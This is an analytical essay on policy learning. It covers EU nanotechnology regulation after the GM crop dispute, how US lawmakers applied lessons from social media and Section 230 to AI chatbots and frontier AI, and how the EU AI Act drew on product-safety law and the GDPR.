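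In 2008 the European Commission concluded that existing legislation covered most of the risks of nanotechnology but might need changes as information came in. The EU then added clauses to laws already under revision instead of writing a separate nanotechnology law. The Cosmetics Regulation of 2009, for instance, requires a safety assessment for nanomaterials and the word "nano" in brackets on the label.

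### Three possible instances of learning

Jaspers argues that experience with GM crops profoundly affected these policies, but admits that learning is "difficult to conclusively prove". The evidence, which consists of officials' statements and the general shape of the debate, suggests three changes.

The Commission moved early on nanotechnology. During the GM dispute, individual countries had set their own restrictions, EU policy had drifted towards the strictest of them, and the Commission had lost control of the agenda. In 2004 it promised "timely" regulation of nanotechnology and a re-examination of existing law, which Jaspers interprets as an attempt to act before member states did. This move is clearly connected to the earlier loss of control. But it is an example of political learning, because the Commission had learned how to keep its authority over other governments and may have had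 no new view about which rules prevent harm.

Another change was the rapid turn to risk research. Officials had spent years arguing over whether uncertainty about GM crops justified precaution. Between 2003 and about 2007, the nanotechnology debate moved to how to reduce the uncertainty. This is weaker evidence of learning, because anyone faced with an unfamiliar particle would want to know whether it is toxic. The EU had also learned something when it created its scientific committees, but these already existed, and nanotechnology regulators largely inherited them.

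The remaining change was that officials and companies invited campaign groups to meetings, paid for their training, and promised engagement in almost every policy document. Jaspers doubts that anyone can tell whether this changed decisions, and says the aim may have been only to influence the groups and monitor them. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon feared that British officials who used to blame the public for not understanding science would now see the problem as too little public engagement, which more events could fix.

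### Other reasons for the quiet

By 2012 nanotechnology had caused very little public conflict in Europe, apart from some disrupted debates in France. This is poor evidence of learning if nanotechnology would have caused little conflict anyway, and there are several reasons to think it might have.

Jaspers notes that environmental and consumer groups were still fighting over GM crops and REACH, the EU's large new chemicals law, and had few people or funds to spare for nanotechnology. Green members of the European Parliament did much of the work on it instead. Fewer than half of Europeans knew what nanotechnology was.

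Low public awareness probably did more than campaigners' lack of time to prevent a movement against nanoparticles in sunscreen. Kearnes and colleagues found that British groups had been slow to campaign against GM crops too. Greenpeace protested against a shipload of GM soya in 1996 but was unsure what to do next, and Friends of the Earth joined in only in 1998. By their account, the national groups were mostly responding to existing public unease. If that is right, more time and money alone would not have enabled campaigners to start a movement against nanoparticles.

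GM organisms and nanotechnology may also be less alike than policymakers assumed. McCray's *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2* argues that protests against GM organisms were almost certain because they are alive, companies release them into the environment, and people eat many of them. Nanotechnology often involves nothing biological. People at the time also compared it with asbestos, nuclear fallout and the gene-splicing research that scientists debated at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and their choice of comparison depended on how they defined nanotechnology. Jaspers rejects the idea that technical differences explain the contrast, but his argument rests on similarities in uncertainty, ethics and industry structure, and gives little weight to the fact that one of the technologies was used in food.

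These explanations account for the lack of public complaint better than for the policy. Low awareness cannot explain why Britain ordered an inquiry in 2003 or why the Commission promised action in 2004, since officials do not usually hurry to regulate something nobody is complaining about.

Converging interests are a more serious rival explanation, because they could also account for the policy. The Commission had invested so much in nanotechnology that it had a great deal to lose from a backlash, and an investor in that position would try to protect its investment whatever had happened to GM crops. Makers of cosmetics and food packaging wanted clear rules for the ingredients they bought, and most companies preferred amendments to existing law over a new statute.

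Although the Commission's interests gave it a motive, it also needed some reason to expect a backlash and to believe that early regulation would help prevent one. Its experience with GM crops provided that reason. In 2006 the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, said that public concerns had to be taken into account whether or not they were justified, and that problems Europe neglected "will come back later with more force". An official with no memory of GM crops might well have thought that regulation would only alarm people.

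The move from GM crops to nanotechnology involved some learning about when and how to consult the public, most clearly in Britain, and political learning in the European Commission. Both findings could be true even if this learning was not why nanotechnology caused little public controversy.

### Twelve late lessons

Nanomaterials may be unsafe or poorly regulated even when the public is calm about them. In 2001 the European Environment Agency drew twelve "late lessons from early warnings" from fourteen histories of hazards that governments recognised too late, including asbestos and mad cow disease. Steffen Foss Hansen, Andrew Maynard and others checked nanotechnology against this list in the journal *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008. They concluded that its promoters and regulators were doing some things right but were "still in danger of repeating old, and potentially costly, mistakes".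 In *Nanotechnology*, a 2008 press release from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, Hansen summarised the faults: the same government bodies often promoted and regulated the technology, research on risks was weak, and the public had too little part in decisions.

*Nanotechnology*, which Hansen, Maynard and colleagues updated for the agency's second report in 2013, graded the main European scientific reports and regulations on each lesson. One plus meant a passing mention, two meant substantial discussion, and three meant a strategy for dealing with the problem. No report or regulation received three pluses on any lesson. Nearly all acknowledged ignorance and uncertainty, but few addressed keeping regulators independent, and none considered whether something other than nanotechnology might meet the same need.

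Much of the law applied to nanomaterials came from earlier chemicals regulation. Regulators in Europe and the United States identified chemicals by their molecular structure, so nanoscale silver counted as ordinary silver even though its size can change how it behaves. REACH left it unclear whether a nanomaterial was a new substance. Some companies registered carbon nanotubes as new, while others, including Bayer, treated them as a form of graphite.

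Scientific committees also recommended case-by-case review for nanoparticles, because small differences in shape or coating can alter toxicity. But single-walled carbon nanotubes alone could come in as many as 50,000 variants, and Hansen and colleagues doubted that regulators had the time or money to assess materials one by one. Beringer's committee had earlier struggled to combine the effects of just a handful of genes. Nuclear and chemical experts had developed the procedure, which then spread to GM crops and nanotechnology with its central limitation unresolved.

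Spending on safety research is a firmer measure of whether anyone took the lessons seriously, because the money could have gone to development. Hansen and Gee calculated that research on environmental, health and safety risks received 2.3% of EU funding for nanotechnology, which should have benefited from the lessons of biotechnology, compared with 4% for biotechnology itself. The 4% figure is a poor guide to spending on GM crop safety, because about €200 million of the €273 million it represents came from a single programme on genomics and health, which had little to do with crops. In the next programme, the first three rounds of funding produced one safety project on GM organisms, worth €2.6 million, out of a budget of €1.9 billion for food, agriculture and biotechnology. Nanotechnology compares well with that, but its share was still less than half of the 5% that Hansen and Gee recommend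 as a minimum.

Miller (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the public interest*, saw a "clear inconsistency" between the lessons governments and companies said they had learned from GM food and what they then did. The evidence supports this criticism for funding and the content of the law, where early promises led to small amendments. The criticism is less fair to the British inquiry, which changed how officials approached nanotechnology.

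There was some instrumental learning within nanotechnology itself. Britain and the United States first asked companies to report voluntarily which nanomaterials they made. The British scheme received 13 submissions in two years, and 31 organisations responded to the American one. Hansen and colleagues think it unsurprising, given these results, that France and California made reporting compulsory. They cite no official who gave that reason, but the order of events is consistent with it, and the new rules dropped the voluntary element that had failed.

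### The American version of the lesson

Americans also drew on the GM controversy, but often took a different lesson from it. In April 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress that nanotechnology had a high "wow index" but that public concerns could turn "wow into yuck and ultimately into bankrupt", as they had for GM organisms. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology. The early papers repeatedly described GM crops as a promising technology that an ill-informed public had rejected, implying that the remedy was to educate people. A 2003 law on nanotechnology research accordingly funded public education and studies of public opinion.

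If Kearnes and colleagues are right about Britain, this was the wrong lesson. British officials assumed throughout the GM dispute that people objected because they did not understand the science, and that assumption made the dispute worse. Someone who concludes from the dispute that the public needs more information has learned in the sense of changing a belief, but the new belief rests on the officials' mistaken assumption.

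American chemical law, meanwhile, did not change. Nanomaterials came under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let companies keep much of their data confidential and required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a substance might pose an unreasonable risk before demanding tests. Regulators had good evidence that the law worked badly. The agency had tried to ban asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and according to Bosso the agency had not tried to use the law to take any substance off the market since.

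Democrats in Congress acted on that record in 2009 and 2010, when they tried to rewrite the law, largely because they doubted that it could handle new nanomaterials. Republicans and smaller chemical companies resisted, and the effort collapsed when Republicans won the House of Representatives. This was close to a pure case of a blocked lesson, because Democrats had formed an early belief about how the old rule had performed and made a specific proposal, which was defeated. Reform stayed blocked until 2016. By then so many chemical companies and environmental groups considered it essential that a compromise passed both chambers with surprising ease. The compromise widened the agency's powers and limited what companies could claim as confidential, though Bosso reports that critics found the improvements modest and objected that it overrode stronger state rules.

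## What did American lawmakers take from social media?

Americans who think Congress mishandled social media often begin with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, before any of the large platforms existed. It forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher of what somebody else posts on it. If a user libels a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but not the forum. Another provision protects sites that take material down in good faith. Congress added it because a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for its users' posts in 1995, partly because Prodigy moderated them, which made it safer for companies not to review posts at all.

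Courts came to read the protection broadly. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send hundreds of strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick complained to the company repeatedly and then sued it, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019, largely because of Section 230. States could not restore such lawsuits, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. Congress has significantly narrowed the protection only once, in 2018, for cases involving sex trafficking.

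By 2020 many members of both parties regretted Section 230, though for different reasons. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed in 2019 to withdraw its protection from large platforms that could not show they were politically neutral. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted to withdraw it where platforms carried images of child abuse. All three were on the Senate Judiciary Committee when it began to consider AI.

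### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the record of the hearing published the same day, is the best single source for what senators thought they had learned from social media.

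Much of the lesson lawmakers drew from social media was about timing. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late again. Marcus agreed, saying that many unfortunate decisions about social media "got locked in".

Other senators focused on the rule that protects online platforms from some lawsuits. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, recalled that the government had been inclined to leave online platforms alone so that a new industry could grow, and he was unhappy with the result. Graham described a mother who tells a company three times that its app is being used to bully her child. The company has promised in its terms of use to prevent bullying, but it does nothing, the child dies by suicide, and the family cannot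 sue. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that nobody should "do that again".

Durbin asked Altman what lessons from Section 230 applied to AI. Altman said he did not know yet, but thought a very new technology needed a new framework. He later told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that it was tempting to use the frame of social media, "but this is not social media". A person uses ChatGPT alone, can check or change what it writes, and needs some other service to spread the result.

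These differences matter for false election stories, which was Klobuchar's subject, but much less for a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI's business was different because it did not depend on advertising, and that it would even prefer people to use ChatGPT less because it was short of chips. That distinction weakened when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Some social media companies also now run chatbots. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a Reuters investigation of what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had permitted its own chatbots to do. These developments are reasons to think it more likely than it seemed in 2023 that AI companies will behave like social media companies.

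The senators' views on Section 230 clearly came before their views on chatbots, so they pass the timing test, but this adds little evidence of learning. Graham's example is better evidence because it concerns how a rule worked, while much of the rest of the hearing concerned how badly the technology had turned out.

Blumenthal also listed what Congress should require of AI companies: testing, disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers, limits on some uses, and liability for harm. Researcher access is the item most closely tied to social media. Klobuchar and Coons already had a bill to give researchers platform data, and the European Union had just made this a legal duty in its Digital Services Act. Luca Belli drew the same remedy from working at Twitter. It has so far had little influence on the main American AI statutes, and neither California's frontier AI law nor New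 York's requires it.

### Suing the maker

A month after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have amended Section 230 so that its immunity no longer covered claims involving a company's use or provision of generative AI. The drafters must have had the earlier law in mind, so the bill clearly passes the design test. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

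The bill might not have changed much for chatbots. Section 230 protects a company only for information from another provider, and a company that helps create a statement counts as a provider of it. Marcus made the same point to Graham when he distinguished reproducing content from generating it. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not protect generative AI. The bill would have removed doubt about this, but it might also have exposed ordinary platforms to liability when users retouched a photograph with their AI tools.

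In September 2025, Durbin and Hawley introduced the more ambitious AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. It had not become law by early December 2026.

Lawyers had more success, using an argument they had developed against social media companies. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They argued that Snap had designed a dangerous product, not that anyone had posted something harmful, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim. Lawyers then brought many more cases against social media companies over addictive design, and Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* describes leading companies defending themselves in state and federal trials.

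The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded to sue social media companies, helped Megan Garcia sue the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. Garcia claimed that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, accepting that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230. It argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, which the judge was not prepared to accept at that stage. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

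Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed the ruling, and most of the later suits against chatbot makers have not yet established how far it applies. But the legal theory clearly came from social media litigation, as did some of the lawyers. They had seen one kind of claim fail under Section 230 and another survive, and they brought the kind that survived. This is instrumental learning, but by lawyers rather than lawmakers.

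In Congress, the lesson about liability is best described as blocked. Its supporters accepted it early and wrote it into specific bills. Asking for unanimous consent requires very little of a senator, so the 2023 attempt alone would be consistent with symbolic learning. The 2025 bill, which was more demanding and had sponsors from both parties, makes it more likely that the senators were sincere.

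### Chatbots and children

Lawmakers have gone furthest on child safety. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots by August 2026, and several in Congress.

California's companion-chatbot law has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, to keep sexually explicit images from users they know to be minors, and to remind those minors at least every three hours to take a break. It also lets people sue over violations. The suicide procedure probably owes little to social media, because the deaths of chatbot users are enough to explain it. The break reminder probably owes more, because it treats time spent on a service as a harm in itself, as critics of news feeds did, and platforms such as Instagram already offered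 similar reminders voluntarily. An early draft would also have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that critics of social media often compare to slot machines. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed.

New York's legislature chose a simpler rule in June 2026, when it gave final approval to a bill that would stop companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. The vote was unanimous, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), and the attorney general could seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

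Several federal bills borrow from the same stock of ideas:

- The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications.
- Hawley's GUARD Act would require every user of a companion chatbot to prove their age.
- The SAFE BOTs Act, from the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, regulates how chatbots behave with users instead of who may use them, a contrast that the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, uses to argue for Houchin's approach.
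- The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced in June, is partly about emotional dependence on chatbots, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported.

None of these has become law. The House passed a package on children's online safety by a large margin on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that the Senate had different versions of some of the same measures. In August, a Senate committee approved four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Congress has therefore added chatbots to a dispute about social media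 that it had failed to settle for years.

The reasons sponsors give often fail the performance test. The *Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Initiative* (2026), a one-page case for the House effort from Rep. Guthrie's office, reports that heavy users of social media are more likely to be bullied, to feel sad and to report suicide risk. These may be good reasons to act, but they do not help anyone choose between age checks, time limits and lawsuits.

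The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls*, a background paper for a hearing, examines the tools that parents already have for social media, games and chatbots, and finds them underused, hard to navigate and often ineffective. This evidence of how a remedy performed counts against bills that rely mainly on parental controls. One family's experience also suggests that such controls are not enough. The parents of J.F., a 17-year-old in Texas, had banned social media at home and set up Apple's parental controls, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026). In December 2024 J.F.'s mother sued Character.AI. The institute concludes that the voluntary approach has failed, and wants companies to provide custodial accounts and regular safety disclosures. Its proposal still depends on parents, but it would legally require companies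 to give them tools that work.

Some of this is real learning, including social learning, because the newer bills blame the product's design for harm that people used to blame on strangers, bullies or indecent material. That idea came largely from experience with social media. But many of the policy instruments are inherited, and some of the learning was political. Durbin boasted at the 2023 hearing that the Judiciary Committee had just passed four bills on online child abuse without a vote against. Legislators could see from this that child safety was the part of technology policy on which the two parties would vote together.

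Companies have learned too. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. A narrow definition of "companion" can greatly weaken a law about companion chatbots.

### New mistakes for old

In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the attempt to draw lessons from social media. It argues that people who regret the slow response to social media assume an early one would have made things better. But Americans disagree about what "better" means, with some wanting platforms to remove more content and others less. Even where they agree on a goal, such as privacy, Congress has failed for years to agree on a law. Laws can also have unintended effects. ITIF says,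 for example, that the attempt to reduce online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. Since lawmakers still can't agree on how to regulate social media, ITIF doubts they could have done it twenty years ago, when they knew less.

Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996, before Facebook existed, and has barely managed to revise it since. For anyone who thinks it was a mistake, it is an example of an early rule that lasted too long. Senators tend to say both that Congress should act sooner and that it should never repeat Section 230. These positions are compatible only if early rules are easy to change, for instance because they expire after a few years.

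ITIF is less convincing on whether there was any harm to prevent. Scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does, and the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. But the evidence now goes beyond a correlation between sadness and screen time. Facebook reached American colleges at different dates, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students before and after it arrived. They found that it had made students' mental health worse. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* notes that nearly all the professional and government bodies that reviewed the research on screens expressed concern about children's health. This evidence justifies some precaution, though it does not show which precaution would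 have worked.

ITIF's case is stronger on the choice of policy tools. Ambrose, who writes for ITIF, accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for chatbot rules, but argues that legislators are copying age verification, content restrictions and outright bans from social media regulation without asking whether they worked there. Ambrose prefers an optional signal that parents set once on a child's device and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check.

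Judges have rejected several of the social media laws that Ambrose has in mind. In 2025 federal judges struck down an Arkansas law requiring social media companies to verify users' ages and an Ohio law requiring parental consent, ruling that both violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A judge also blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which would have made companies assess how their services might harm children. A chatbot law that copies these provisions could easily be struck down or blocked too.

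But the courts have not ruled out regulation. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, and in September an appeals court let California enforce most of a law against addictive feeds for minors. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots have an even weaker claim to protection because they answer individual users and are not "modern public squares". Thayer advocates such rules, and the argument may be too optimistic, since a private conversation can also be speech. Judging by the record so far, a rule about a specific design feature, such as notifications at night, has a better chance of surviving in court than one that makes every adult show identification before using a general service. The GUARD Act takes the riskier approach, although its limitation to companion chatbots may help it.

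### The internet of the 1990s

Opponents of AI regulation draw their own lesson from the same period, which is that light regulation helped American companies dominate the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration said the private sector should lead the development of electronic commerce and governments should avoid undue restrictions. The following year Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, a ban it later extended and then made permanent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that when Americans worried about what children might see online, industry and other private groups supplied most of the solutions, including filters and parental controls.

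The success was real, but it is hard to say how much of it came from light regulation. The United States also had plentiful venture capital, strong universities and a huge home market. Congress did intervene, too, passing laws on children's privacy and copyright and, in Section 230, giving internet companies a legal protection that most businesses do not have. Supporters of the 1990s policy, who cite the companies that grew under it, are often judging the same decision as critics of Section 230, who cite the injuries.

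Cruz, who became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, cited the early internet that May as a model for AI. The same month, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium resembled the 1998 tax ban, which also suspended state action for a fixed period to protect a young industry. But it was far broader, because it would have suspended most state regulation of AI, rather than just taxes, without replacing it with federal rules.

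The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had briefly agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have lasted five years and made some allowance for child-safety laws. She then abandoned it, arguing that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. She had been trying to pass such laws for years, and had complained at the 2023 hearing that there was still no national standard for online privacy.

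This is probably the clearest case of a lesson from social media changing a federal decision about AI. Congress had promised national rules for platforms and never delivered them, so Blackburn saw a promise of national rules for AI as a poor reason to give up state rules. The position put Blackburn at odds with Republican leaders. Blackburn had other motives, since Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations and Blackburn was preparing to run for governor. But those motives already existed when Blackburn accepted the compromise, so they do not explain why it fell short.

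### Overriding the states

In November 2025 Republican lawmakers tried again, circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed to get it into a second bill before the end of the year. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

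None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. They may still have had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

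Members of Congress moved from debating whether to override state laws to debating what the states should get in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that combined federal rules for frontier developers with an override of some state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because its override was too sweeping.

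The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it expressly leaves state protections for minors in place. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an arrangement called "floor preemption". Trahan's position will be stronger in January, when Democrats take control of the House. Senate negotiators have also considered overriding state laws in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

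On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, essentially the three areas in the FRONTIER Act. It too would leave child-safety laws alone, but it offered less in return for overriding the other laws. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft read as though business interests had won.

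Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into bill text and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that by circulating a bill, a company tells Congress what it would settle for. Anthropic has since called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite it.

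The exemption for children in these texts reflects political learning. The House's moratorium of May 2025 had no specific exception for child safety. After the Senate rejected it by 99 to 1, Trump's order excluded child-safety laws from the override it asked officials to draft, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft exempted them too. The evidence about social media had hardly changed in that time, but people who wanted to override state laws had learned from the vote that they could not include child-safety laws.

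### Frontier rules and the missing platforms

The lesson about acting early comes up readily in speeches about general rules for frontier AI, but there is little sign of it in the drafts. Anthropic's draft defined a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, thresholds taken from California's AI law. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan required independent audits, an idea that IAPP's *A view from DC* traces to a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. Congress was mostly copying the states' AI laws, which have little to do with social media. The "duty of care" discussed in the Senate talks does appear in the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote for social media. But it is a standard idea in negligence law, so its reappearance is only weak evidence that lawmakers were drawing on their experience with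 social media.

At first glance, whistleblower protection seems a more likely lesson from social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal internal documents about the company's effects on teenagers, and much of what Congress knows about platforms came from those documents. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which had not passed by December 2026. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) note in *US Federal* that the June draft also contained such protections.

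Haugen's example may have made senators more receptive to Grassley's bill, but its clauses seem to draw more on the criticism of OpenAI and on existing employment law. The bill covers dangers that break no existing law, and it prevents companies from making employees sign away their right to report. In 2024 OpenAI had faced criticism for agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they disparaged the company, and current and former employees of AI companies had asked for protection when they warned about risks that were still legal. Grassley had also championed whistleblowers in other industries for decades, and the bill's remedies, such as reinstatement and back pay, appear in older statutes.

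Some people think applying the lesson about timing to frontier AI was a mistake. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that advocates had rushed to regulate dangers that did not yet exist. Their warnings lost credibility when the dangers did not appear as predicted, and the downsides of regulation were felt before any benefits. Leicht cited SB 1047, a California safety bill whose defeat by the governor's veto in 2024 left behind an organised opposition. In Leicht's view, advocates should have built up expert institutions and waited for more tangible risks.

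Events have supported Leicht in part. California and New York both passed narrower frontier laws in 2025, so the early defeat did less lasting damage than Leicht feared. But federal interest grew sharply only after April 2026, when, as Bullock recounts, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI changed their tone within weeks. They were reacting to the model's abilities, after three years of speeches about social media had failed to move them.

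## How much of European and Chinese AI law came from earlier internet and product law?

When the European Union and China turned to regulating AI, both already had recent internet laws, and the EU also had more than thirty years of common product-safety law. The European Commission drew on that older body of law, including the rules for lifts and toys, when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It had not been obvious that either the EU or China would build on existing law. *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 European Parliament document that rejected the internet and mobile phones as starting points for thinking about AI, because the break with the past would be too great.

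### Rules for lifts and toys

The EU regulates more than twenty kinds of product under a template called the New Legislative Framework, which began in 1985 and took its present form in 2008. A law that follows the template sets only broad "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not choke a child. Private standards bodies turn these into detailed technical standards at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standards has met the requirements. In a step called conformity assessment, the manufacturer checks the product or, for some riskier kinds, has an approved outside body check it. The product then gets a CE mark and can be sold anywhere in the EU. National inspectors, known as market surveillance authorities, look for unsafe products on sale.

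The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk systems. For instance, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep logs, write technical documentation and ensure a person can oversee the results. The company then assesses its own compliance, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

The EU borrowed openly from the framework. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found that much of the proposal's wording came from the 2008 decision that set up the framework. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the official study behind the proposal, describes the Act as legislation "built as" part of the framework, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls it a module that inherits the framework's mechanisms "by design".

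The requirements that developers must check under the high-risk rules owe a good deal to recent work on AI, although the procedure for enforcing them is much older. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts on AI, whose ethics guidelines listed requirements such as human oversight, transparency and robustness. The experts revised the guidelines after more than 500 submissions, and over 350 organisations then tried out a checklist based on them.

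That procedure assumes, as the 2008 decision states, that the manufacturer is best placed to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. The EU does not make this assumption about medicines, which a public authority must approve before sale. The assumption suits a lift, whose maker can calculate how much weight the cable will hold. It is more doubtful for hiring software, which may treat older applicants unfairly for reasons its developer can't see and may behave differently with each employer's applicants.

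The Act's bans have another origin. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the proposed bans on manipulative AI resemble a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which forbids sellers to "materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour. The proposal extended this to decisions unrelated to buying, but the bans applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore expected them to add little to existing law.

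### What data protection law contributed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, was the EU's best-known digital law when the Commission began work on AI. The AI Act follows its pattern in several ways. Both laws apply to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, set fines as a share of worldwide turnover (up to 4% under the GDPR and 7% for the worst breaches of the AI Act), and create a board of national regulators. These similarities are weak evidence of learning, since a drafter in Brussels would have used these features anyway.

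The GDPR also influenced what the European Commission left out. Some organisations wanted anyone using a high-risk AI system to assess its effects on fundamental rights first. The Commission rejected this in 2021 because the GDPR already required users of such systems to carry out data protection impact assessments, which they could interpret broadly enough to cover other rights. Its stated reason was only that this duty existed, not that companies had interpreted it broadly in practice. The European Parliament disagreed, and the final Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess effects on fundamental rights.

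Lawmakers corrected the GDPR in one respect. A developer who wants to know whether hiring software discriminates by ethnicity usually needs to know some applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data and had no specific exemption for detecting bias. The Commission's proposal added one, but only for developers of high-risk systems, a limit that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2021. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, later extended the exemption to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems. The exemption passes the design test because it repairs a particular defect in the GDPR and would make no sense without that law. It is a good but narrow example of instrumental learning.

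### Two kinds of systemic risk

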